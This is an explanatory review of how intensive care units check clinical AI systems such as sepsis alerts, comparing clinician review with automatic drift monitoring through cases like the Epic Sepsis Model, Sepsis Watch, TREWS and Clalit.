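# Dual validation of clinical AI in intensive care: checking by algorithm and by clinician as a safeguard against degradation

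## What is checked in intensive care, and who checks it

Dual validation of a clinical AI system means checking its output twice, once by an automatic method and once by a clinician. The automatic method may be a statistical monitor, a fixed rule or a second model. The clinician, a doctor or nurse, decides whether to accept, change or reject an output, or judges whether the system as a whole still works. The aim is to notice a loss of accuracy before it harms patients, which could happen quickly in an intensive care unit (ICU).

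An ICU treats a small number of patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Some need ventilators to breathe, and others need continuous drug infusions to maintain their blood pressure. Bedside monitors constantly record heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, laboratories return blood results around the clock, and staff add notes and scans. *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ICU as one of the most data-intensive environments in health care. A patient can go from stable to shock within minutes, so doctors often act before all the results are back. Alarms sound often and many need no action, so an alert from an AI system has to compete for attention.

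Intensive care units collect a lot of data on few patients. A unit may record thousands of measurements on one patient in a day, but it records only one survival outcome for that patient. Staff therefore have plenty of data for checking whether a model's inputs have changed, but they have to wait for cases to accumulate before they can check whether its predictions still come true.

### The tools

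Risk scores are the oldest kind of tool. APACHE and SOFA, which ICUs used long before machine learning, use a patient's abnormal measurements to score the severity of illness. The Hemodynamic Stability Index, a newer example, uses machine learning to estimate which patients' circulation is about to become unstable. Ji and colleagues report that it predicts this better than any single measurement.

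Sepsis alerts apply the same idea to one disease. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the hospital-software company Epic Systems, calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

Treatment recommendations go further and propose an action. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, a method that learns from recorded sequences of treatments and results which action tends to lead to the best outcome, to suggest how much fluid a patient in septic shock should receive. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describe most of the evidence for such fluid strategies as retrospective, so these tools are largely being tested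 by researchers rather than used in ICUs. Finally, language models write text, such as draft discharge summaries, and their typical fault is a plausible but false detail.

The evidence available for checking depends on the type of output. Checkers can compare a risk score or sepsis alert with an outcome label, which is the result recorded later, such as death or confirmed sepsis. They can compare a drafted summary with the patient's record immediately. A treatment recommendation is harder to check because nobody observes what would have happened under the treatment that the doctor did not give.

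### How an unchanged model gets worse

A clinical model can start to perform worse even if its code never changes. The usual cause is dataset shift, or drift, which is a difference between the data developers used to build the model and the data it now receives. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, use "dataset shift" only where this difference makes the system underperform. Since plenty of drift does no damage, it seems more useful to call the change in the data "drift" and the loss of accuracy or reliability "degradation".

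The patients may change. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural practices and begins to admit different kinds of patients. The relation between signs and disease may also change while the patients stay much the same. When COVID-19 arrived, fever became a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis, but a model trained on earlier data kept applying the old relation. New treatments can have a similar effect. Statins, for example, left older models of cardiovascular risk miscalibrated.

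Recording and workflow also change, even when the patients do not. A hospital may adopt a new edition of the diagnostic codes, a laboratory may switch to a more sensitive test for troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), or a routine software update may alter the internal definition of a variable. The model then receives data with a new meaning under the old variable name.

A model can also become less reliable because doctors act on its predictions. If an alert prompts them to treat early and the patient recovers, the prediction looks wrong in the record. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating health-care AI, cites a simulation on 130,000 ICU admissions in which acting on a model's predictions reduced their validity over time.

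*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how much accuracy a sepsis model loses to drift. The researchers built the model on ICU admissions from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to admissions from 2017 to 2019, flagging any patient whose predicted risk four hours after admission was above 10%. Per 100 patients, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the 2008 to 2010 admissions. Nurses might well notice the extra false alarms, but the extra missed case, which is the more dangerous error, would be much harder to see from the bedside.

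Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large health-care organisation. Their parameters and thresholds stayed the same throughout the study, but all four departed from their performance at validation. The losses were more closely associated with changes in workflow, tracked through signals such as missing and late inputs, than with changes in the patient population. Because the four systems are anonymous and the links are associations, it is uncertain whether losses in an ICU would also follow workflow more closely than patient population. Not every model degrades over a short period. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, plotted the weekly accuracy of the second version of Epic's model from March to August 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group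 in the north-eastern United States, and detected no drift in performance.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

"Accuracy" covers two properties, and a model can have one without the other. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have an event above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For sepsis, this is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which events occur.

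Suppose a model assigns a 2% risk of sepsis to 900 patients and a 30% risk to another 100. In the first year, 18 of the 900 and 30 of the 100 develop sepsis, so calibration is perfect, and the AUROC is 0.78. Then the hospital improves its infection control and sepsis halves in both groups, to 9 cases and 15. The model still assigns the same risks, so it predicts 48 cases when only 24 occur. The AUROC falls only to 0.77, because the high-risk group is still the one at higher risk. A rule to start antibiotics above a 20% predicted risk made sense when the high-risk group's real risk was 30%. The rule still covers that group now that its real risk is 15%, and the AUROC does not reveal the change.

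Kopanitsa saw the same order of events in practice. Calibration worsened in all four systems, often before discrimination detectably changed. A model can also rank patients well and be poorly calibrated from the start. In the evaluation by Dutta and colleagues, the second version of Epic's model reached an AUROC of 0.89, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. A clinician who reads the score as a percentage will misjudge most patients' risk, even though the model ranks them well.

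### A poor model is not a degraded one

The system behind the best-known failure in this field had never performed better, at least at the hospital that reported the failure, so its poor performance there was not degradation.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It added little to the doctors' own checks, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

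Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, attributed the gap to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. So the model had not decayed between Epic's test and Michigan's; the two had measured different things. (Michigan's pause of the alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, is a separate event, which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to drift.)

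This distinction matters for dual validation. A monitor that compares this month's performance with last month's would never have flagged the model at Michigan, because consistently poor performance does not trigger such a monitor. Only a local test before or soon after installation finds that kind of fault.

Later evaluations of the original version mostly agree with Michigan's, but their results vary widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65, though results differed so much between sites that the average describes no particular hospital. Dutta and colleagues cite one evaluation that found 0.83 and another in which the figure dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment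 began. That last result fits Singh's explanation that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicion.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe Epic's current product, but they remain relevant because more than 100 organisations still ran the original as of August 2025.

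The newer figures also call for caution. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged encounters were false alarms. The analysis left out patients who became septic within the first hour and had no blood count yet, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live during the study, and an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders form part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so an alert could have contributed to the sepsis diagnosis against which it was judged correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

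None of these numbers describes an ICU. Dutta and colleagues scored each prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. They attribute the lower ICU result to nearly all ICU patients already being at high risk and having abnormal measurements, which leaves the model less to tell them apart by. Intensive care doctors should therefore expect the model to perform worse than its headline figure, even before any degradation.

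### Three arrangements that pass for a double check

"Dual validation" has no agreed definition, and people use it and similar phrases for at least three arrangements.

In one arrangement, a clinician reviews each output before anyone acts on it. Sepsis Watch, an early-warning system that Nguyen and colleagues describe, can work this way: a rapid response nurse looks at the patients the model has flagged and decides whether to escalate. Hospitals that adopted the approach gave antibiotics sooner. Strictly speaking, this is a single check, because the nurse is checking the model. The model counts as a second check only if it is seen as checking the ward staff. The nurse also sees only flagged patients, so cases the model misses do not reach her this way.

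Another arrangement applies the automatic check to the system as a whole. Software tracks the model's inputs, outputs and results over weeks or months, while clinicians audit the model and report what looks wrong. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues set out a version of this as a checklist, with separate tasks for a hospital committee and frontline staff for each cause of drift. After an update to the record system, for instance, the committee watches for statistical changes in the model's inputs and outputs, and clinicians flag any model that seems to behave differently for some group of patients. This is an expert recommendation, and the letter does not include a trial of it. The arrangement also does not protect an individual patient whose prediction is wrong unless a clinician objects.

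The remaining arrangement places a second model between the AI system and the clinician, and it suits generated text best. For example, one language model drafts a discharge summary, a second program compares each statement with the record and withholds those it cannot support, and a doctor reads and signs the rest. This is the most literal form of dual validation because both checks act on the same output within minutes. An error that passes both checks is a joint miss. The doctor may read the text less closely because a program has already cleared it.

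Evidence that one arrangement works does not show that the others do. A trial of nurses reviewing alerts cannot show whether a monthly statistical report would have caught a faulty software update, and a monitor that reliably finds such faults may still fail to catch a single invented drug dose.

### Catching the AI's errors and making fewer errors

People who argue about double checking often confuse two questions: whether two checks catch more of the AI's errors than one, and whether a clinician and an AI system working together make fewer errors than either would alone. The answers can differ because a clinician who reviews the AI's advice may also reject correct advice.

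Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and a doctor reviews them all. She replaces six of the wrong recommendations with correct decisions, but she also replaces nine of the 90 correct ones with mistakes. Her review has caught 60% of the AI's errors, but patients have received 13 wrong decisions, four that she missed and nine that she introduced, compared with 10 if the AI's recommendations had all been followed. If she would have made 20 mistakes without the AI, she still does better with it. A study that reports only one of these three results can make the arrangement look like a success or a failure.

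*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), argues that the right comparison is often between clinicians with AI support and clinicians without it. It also describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to a language model did no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone outscored both groups. The trial used diagnostic exercises rather than ICU decisions, but it challenges the assumption that adding a clinician to an accurate system must make it safer, because correct information was lost between the model's answer and the doctor's.

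## The case for the clinician as the main check

The argument for making the clinician the main check is that clinicians have information the model lacks. In a diagnostic exercise the doctor and the model work from the same written case, but in an ICU the nurse at the bedside can also see that a patient has turned grey or is fighting the ventilator. She may have heard from the family that he was walking that morning, and she may know that an alarming oxygen reading came from a probe that had slipped off his finger. Little of this enters the record in time for a model to use it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who worked with an AI sepsis alert. Several, including an emergency doctor who said the system "can't help you with what it can't see", pointed to what they could learn only by seeing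 the patient.

Some of the model's information also comes from clinicians. Sepsis Watch, the early-warning system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, takes account of whether staff have given antibiotics or measured lactate, a blood marker that doctors often check when they suspect sepsis. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that these inputs improved the model's performance. As with the original Epic model, some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore come from staff already suspecting it.

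Clinicians can also catch a false alert sooner than a statistical monitor, which has to wait for outcome labels. A nurse can dismiss a sepsis alert in seconds if she knows the patient's heart is racing because he has just had physiotherapy, and this protects him as well as later patients. She can also judge whether an alert is useful to her at that moment, which accuracy figures don't measure. These advantages depend on clinicians recognising wrong advice, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

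### The Michigan pause

The best-known example of clinicians acting as the check comes from Michigan Medicine, which was using the original Epic Sepsis Model when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Nurses began to report a large rise in sepsis alerts. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, recalls that the alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

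The committee acted because nurses complained. Michigan's study of the model's accuracy came out more than a year later and used data from before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* conflates the two events.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the complaint in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, allowing at most one per patient per day, and aligned the counts to the first COVID-19 case. In the eight weeks before that case, 9% or 10% of patients set off an alert on any given day. The share rose to 11% one week after the case, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363,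 while the number of patients in the hospitals fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

The nurses' impression of a surge fits the count, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many fairly healthy patients who rarely set off alerts. Those who remained were sicker on average, so even an accurate model should have flagged a larger share of them.

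The cancellations cannot explain the whole rise, though. Even if the patients who stayed away would have produced none of the original 953 alerts, those alerts would have come from 14% of the smaller census, not 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have another source, and the obvious candidate is COVID-19 itself. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the new alerts may have been for people in real danger. Others may have been the model's errors on an unfamiliar disease. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, including Singh, calls the Michigan alerts "spurious", but the later count does not show whether they were.

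This uncertainty may not matter much to the case for the clinician. An accurate alert can still be useless, because hospitals built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, and a patient with severe COVID-19 may need something else. Even useful alerts do harm if there are more of them than staff can answer. The nurses could tell that the system no longer worked for them without knowing whether the AUROC had fallen, and it is hard to see how any accuracy statistic could have settled that question in their place.

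Still, the nurses noticed a rise in alerts, which a computer could also have counted. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts was well above its usual level by the second week, so a weekly tally might have prompted the same pause sooner. The fault, if it was one, also happened to produce extra alerts. If the system had missed cases instead, the nurses would have had no extra alerts to complain about.

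### What clinicians are supposed to notice

Finlayson and colleagues build a general argument on cases like this. They ask whether clinicians who use AI systems are prepared to identify and report emerging problems, since this is already their responsibility in practice. They recommend that clinicians take note when a model's predictions stop agreeing with their own judgement, and often ask themselves whether their own practice is unusual or has recently changed. The second habit is less obvious but probably more useful, because the clinician only has to know that something feeding the model is different, without having to spot an error in the model's output.

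The letter's checklist groups the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Apart from those for updates to the record system, the main tasks that it gives frontline staff and the governance committee are these:

| What has changed | What frontline staff report or watch for | What the committee does |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test or a device | Any change in how staff collect data | Finds out about new devices in advance and checks the model's outputs |
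| The kinds of patients | Patients unlike those the service usually sees | Tracks patient characteristics and looks for groups with poorer accuracy |
| Treatment or standard of care | A model that begins to overpredict or underpredict risk | Monitors accuracy and calibration |
| The season | Overprediction or underprediction at certain times of year | Looks for seasonal patterns in performance |
| A new disease or other unexpected event | Any model that the event may affect | Monitors performance and keeps a channel open for reports |
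| How staff use the AI itself | Their own cognitive biases, and any use that the system was not meant for | Trains staff and monitors for too much or too little reliance |

The committee should include people who know the AI system and people who know how the hospital will use it. Finlayson and colleagues want reporting to be easy, and they want the committee to acknowledge each report and, where appropriate, tell the person who made it what the committee has done. The remedies range from recalibrating or retraining a model to switching it off for a time, as Michigan did.

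Some of these signs are much easier to see from the bedside than others. A nurse will know that the laboratory has changed its troponin test, but systematic overprediction is harder to notice. If a model gives 20 of a doctor's patients a 30% risk of sepsis when their real risk has fallen to 15%, she should expect six cases from the model's predictions and will probably see about three. But she would also see three or fewer about one time in nine by chance if the model were perfectly calibrated. One doctor's experience over a month or two cannot reliably distinguish an overpredicting model from a calibrated one, and the letter includes no evidence that clinicians can tell them apart.

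The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that predicted deaths among ICU patients from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data-management software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded even identical measurements slightly differently, which broke the relationships the model relied on. No doctor could have seen this by looking at a patient, but every doctor and nurse on the unit would have known that the software had changed. Checking the model seems within clinicians' reach if they report such changes and someone else works out how the changes have affected it.

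### Sepsis Watch

Reports of this kind protect patients in general. Sepsis Watch shows what it takes to have a clinician check the model's output for each patient. Duke launched it in November 2018, after an earlier pop-up alert for sepsis had fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how the replacement worked in the emergency department.

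Every hour the model calculates each adult patient's risk of sepsis, and every five minutes a separate program checks whether any patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. Patients with a risk score above 60% appear as red cards on a tablet, and those who meet the criteria appear as black cards. A rapid response nurse, who belongs to a team that handles deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, looks through the cards and phones the emergency doctor about every red or black one. If the doctor decides that the patient doesn't need treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. The nurse moves a card to the treatment list only after the doctor confirms that treatment is necessary, and then follows up until the recommended tests and antibiotics are complete. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently.

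The doctor is the real check in this design, because the nurse's task was to pass on every flagged case. The nurses soon began to open the patient's chart before calling, though the designers had not asked them to, so that they could present the whole case and answer the doctor's questions. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes another emergency department, where nurses received the alerts and decided whether a doctor needed to know, passing on about 55%. That spares the doctors many calls, but a doctor may never hear about a case that a nurse mistakenly dismissed.

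Duke needed a strong check because most red cards were wrong. At the 60% threshold, only one in five flagged patients had sepsis. The workload was manageable because few patients needed review. On an average day, about seven were at high risk and another 14 already met the criteria. The team had agreed that one nurse should get no more than about four high-risk alerts an hour. A clinician's check depends on a limit like this, which Michigan's nurses no longer had.

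Researchers who interviewed and observed the staff found that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted as they gained experience. This is encouraging, but it rests on 27 interviews and a little over 30 hours of observation, and the team that built the system helped write the account. Neither of the two papers on the rollout reports whether patients did better.

Even at Duke, clinicians were one of several checks. Before launch, the model ran silently for three months while senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases to confirm the threshold. Sendak and colleagues describe how, after launch, software displayed daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs, and a committee of nurses, doctors and managers reviewed the system's use. A one-page fact sheet included advice to stop using the model if colleagues raised concerns about its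 use or if changes in data or population made it perform worse. The whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. A hospital that cites Duke as proof that clinicians can supervise an AI system should probably take those hours into account.

In the same fact sheet, the developers stated that they had neither trained nor evaluated the model on ICU patients, and they told users not to apply it in the ICU without further evaluation.

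### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses a model to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from their record. The 285-bed community hospital where Henry and colleagues held their interviews used it in the emergency department and on all medical and surgical units, including the ICU. TREWS has no dedicated nurse between the model and the clinician who assesses the patient. When the model raises an alert, a doctor or other clinician opens a page in the record, assesses the patient and enters whether sepsis is present. If it is, the same page helps the team manage treatment.

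The developers held back each alert until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction, even though the model might have raised it earlier, because clinicians at that hospital asked for something they could verify. If a model predicts that a stable patient will become septic tomorrow, the doctor has nothing to examine and can only believe the prediction or not. Waiting for signs she can check gives up some of the early warning that hospitals buy these systems for.

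Henry and colleagues report that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, and that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. Most comparable systems get a response to between 6% and 45% of alerts, or need dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and rejected more than half, which suggests that they were not just clicking "yes", though it is not clear from this figure how many of the rejections were right. Few of the clinicians interviewed could explain how the model worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed thresholds. They had learned when to trust it mainly by watching it with different patients and by listening to colleagues.

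Supporters of this approach most often quote a result from the main outcome study, which Adams and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between patients. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.7 to 5.1 points and the relative reduction as 18.7%. Together, these figures imply about 14 deaths per 100 patients with prompt confirmation and nearly 18 without it. The developers also found that antibiotics were ordered almost two hours sooner after prompt confirmation, which could plausibly improve survival.

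But the comparison is observational. Doctors may confirm alerts quickly when sepsis is obvious and hesitate when the case is unusual. The developers did find that clinicians more often dismissed alerts for septic patients with complex or atypical cases, who might die more often however the doctor responds to the alert. Prompt confirmation may also reflect a quiet shift or an attentive doctor, either of which could help the patient in other ways. The bias could run in the opposite direction if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and the review notes that residual confounding remains possible because nobody randomised the clinicians' response.

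There is a further difficulty with using this result as evidence for the clinician's check, and it would remain even if the effect were entirely causal. Every patient in the comparison had sepsis, so every alert was correct. The study estimates what patients gain when a clinician promptly agrees with a correct alert. It contains no information on what they gain when a clinician rejects a wrong one, and that is the whole point of having the check. Read strictly, the result is just as much a warning about what it costs when clinicians are slow to accept good advice. (Suchi Saria, who led the TREWS work and is one of Finlayson's co-authors, is also affiliated with Bayesian Health, a company that has a licence agreement with Johns Hopkins.)

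Better evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review from 2025, found that only three of 11 studies of AI sepsis alerts in emergency care measured what happened to real patients. One was TREWS, and another compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert. The third was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% under usual care. That trial tested the alert and the staff's response to it together. Testing the clinician's check would require comparing the same alerts with and without a clinician's confirmation, and it may be hard to find a hospital willing to go without the confirmation.

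### What experts and the law ask for

Without such trials, expert opinion favours keeping clinicians in charge. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025) sets out the consensus of 22 experts. They want clinicians to lead the introduction of AI into intensive care, and AI systems to support clinical reasoning without replacing it. They recommend training doctors to ask whether an output is plausible, fits with biology and agrees with their clinical reasoning, but do not expect doctors to understand fully how a model reached its answer. Users of TREWS said they already did something similar.

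Besides the clinician's check at the bedside, the consensus calls for hospital committees to oversee AI safety, mandatory performance reporting, and continuous evaluation after a system goes into use. It also warns against overreliance. It makes recommendations but does not measure how often a doctor's sense of plausibility catches an error.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires the design to help overseers stay aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital,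 must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems for triaging emergency patients are on the Act's list, so the December 2027 date applies to them. Most software that informs treatment in an ICU counts as a medical device, which generally falls under the August 2028 date.

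Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a hospital could meet its own obligations while its doctors still missed many errors. A trained doctor with a working override button can reject a bad recommendation, but she may not notice that it is bad. The Act does not rely on her alone, since it also requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after they reach the market.

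## The case for automatic monitoring

Under European law, a trained overseer is expected to notice when an AI system performs unexpectedly. The case for automatic monitoring is that no clinician sees enough patients to do this reliably. A doctor who sees three cases of sepsis where the model predicted six cannot rule out chance. Software that pools the records of ten such doctors can compare the 60 cases the model predicted among 200 patients with the roughly 30 the hospital recorded. If the model were well calibrated, a count that low would occur less than once in 100,000 times, so the pooled records are almost conclusive evidence that it is not.

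Automatic monitoring can also find cases the model missed, which produce no alert for a nurse to question. If a patient whom the model scored as safe collapses overnight, staff treat the collapse and have little reason to look up his score from that evening. A program can check the earlier scores of every patient who deteriorated, including those scored as safe.

An ICU at the University Hospital of Bern uses BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. For *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded its predictions for 212 patients over 114 days. Clinicians had reported frequent alarms just after admission, and the log confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These alarms occurred at about the same rate in patients who stayed stable and in those who later deteriorated. The hospital then stopped sending doctors alarms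 from that hour.

No clinician had reported the other fault, which was that predicted risk was much lower when the last lactate result was old. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors tend to order lactate tests when they are worried, so the model had apparently learned to associate the lack of a recent test with lower risk. A falling score could have reassured a clinician while the patient was getting worse. Researchers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but their test left out the time points with missing measurements, where the effect matters most.

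Researchers found this fault by analysing the log, and no alarm had gone off. The case is therefore more direct evidence for keeping records than for any particular statistical test. Once people know about such a fault, though, a program can check the age of every patient's lactate result around the clock, which no nurse has time to do.

### Checks that need no outcomes

The simplest automatic checks test whether the data arrive. Software counts the predictions made each day, the share of patients missing each input, and the time since each measurement. If a laboratory value suddenly goes missing for half the patients, the likely cause is a broken connection, which the count can reveal within hours. These checks are crude, but they cover signals such as missing and late inputs, which accompanied the losses of performance in Kopanitsa's study.

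In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) describe how the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota monitors Control Tower, a model that estimates which hospital patients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Four data scientists take turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, which takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. They once noticed a gradual fall in troponin tests. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin that did not appear in the training data, so the model was no longer receiving those results. Doctors could presumably still read them in the record, and nothing at the bedside would have looked wrong.

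The next step is to compare the values themselves with those from a reference period, usually the one that supplied the training data. For the population stability index (PSI), an analyst divides an input's range into bands, works out the share of patients in each band in the reference period (r) and now (c), and adds up one term per band:

PSI = Σ (c − r) · ln(c / r)

Suppose 40% of patients used to have a lactate below 1 mmol/L, 40% between 1 and 2, and 20% above 2, and the shares are now 30%, 40% and 30%. The three ranges contribute 0.029, 0 and 0.041 to the population stability index, which comes to 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift. The share of patients with a lactate above 2 has risen by half, but the index is still in the range that analysts usually ignore.

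The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bands. For every value x, software computes F(x), the share of patients at or below x, in each period. The result is the widest gap between the two:

D = max |F_now(x) − F_reference(x)|

In the lactate example, D is at least 0.10, and whether that counts as a shift depends on the number of patients. With 100 patients in each period, D must exceed about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 in each, it must exceed only about 0.06. When a model runs 80,000 times a day, even trivial differences become significant, so the Mayo team also looks at the size of each shift and how heavily the model relies on that input. Testing 126 inputs at the 5% level would also flag about six by chance.

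These tests examine one input at a time, but inputs often change together, as *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* notes for a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration. A more serious limit is that the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the relation as P(Y|X) and the distribution as P(X). If fever becomes a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis but just as many patients have one, no test on temperature readings will detect the change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists new medical guidelines and shifts in clinical practice among the causes of such changes, and both are common in intensive care.

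### The Clalit case

Input monitoring detected a real shift at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organisation. Noori and colleagues describe a model there that predicts which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. One of its 48 inputs is the patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new LDH testing kit. The monitoring system flagged a change in the distribution of LDH values in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

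Because the model predicts events over a year, staff could not have fully scored a prediction made in March 2023 until March 2024, long after the monitor had raised its alarm. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* gives the same reason for monitoring the inputs of a leukaemia model with a two-year outcome.

The benefit to patients is less clear. Clalit's researchers later simulated the model's scores with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points in nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point in about 1%. Noori and colleagues argue that small shifts like this can grow into clinically meaningful errors, and that a shift in a more important input would have caused more harm. That seems right, but here the monitor detected drift that had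 caused very little degradation. The switch was also decided centrally, so a message from the laboratory would have given the model's owners the same warning months earlier.

Clalit's model serves primary care, where a patient's last LDH result may be many months old and new values replace old ones slowly. ICU patients have blood tests far more often, so a new test kit should show up in the data within days and affect the model's scores sooner.

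### Checks that need outcomes

Input tests can suggest that accuracy has changed, but measuring it requires outcome labels. Once these arrive, a hospital can recompute the AUROC every month or quarter and compare it with a limit set in advance. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, a study in cancer care, allowed a model to stay in use only while its AUROC was within 0.10 of the validated value, both overall and in each demographic group. This limit is generous because a model's AUROC could fall from 0.85 to 0.76 and still pass.

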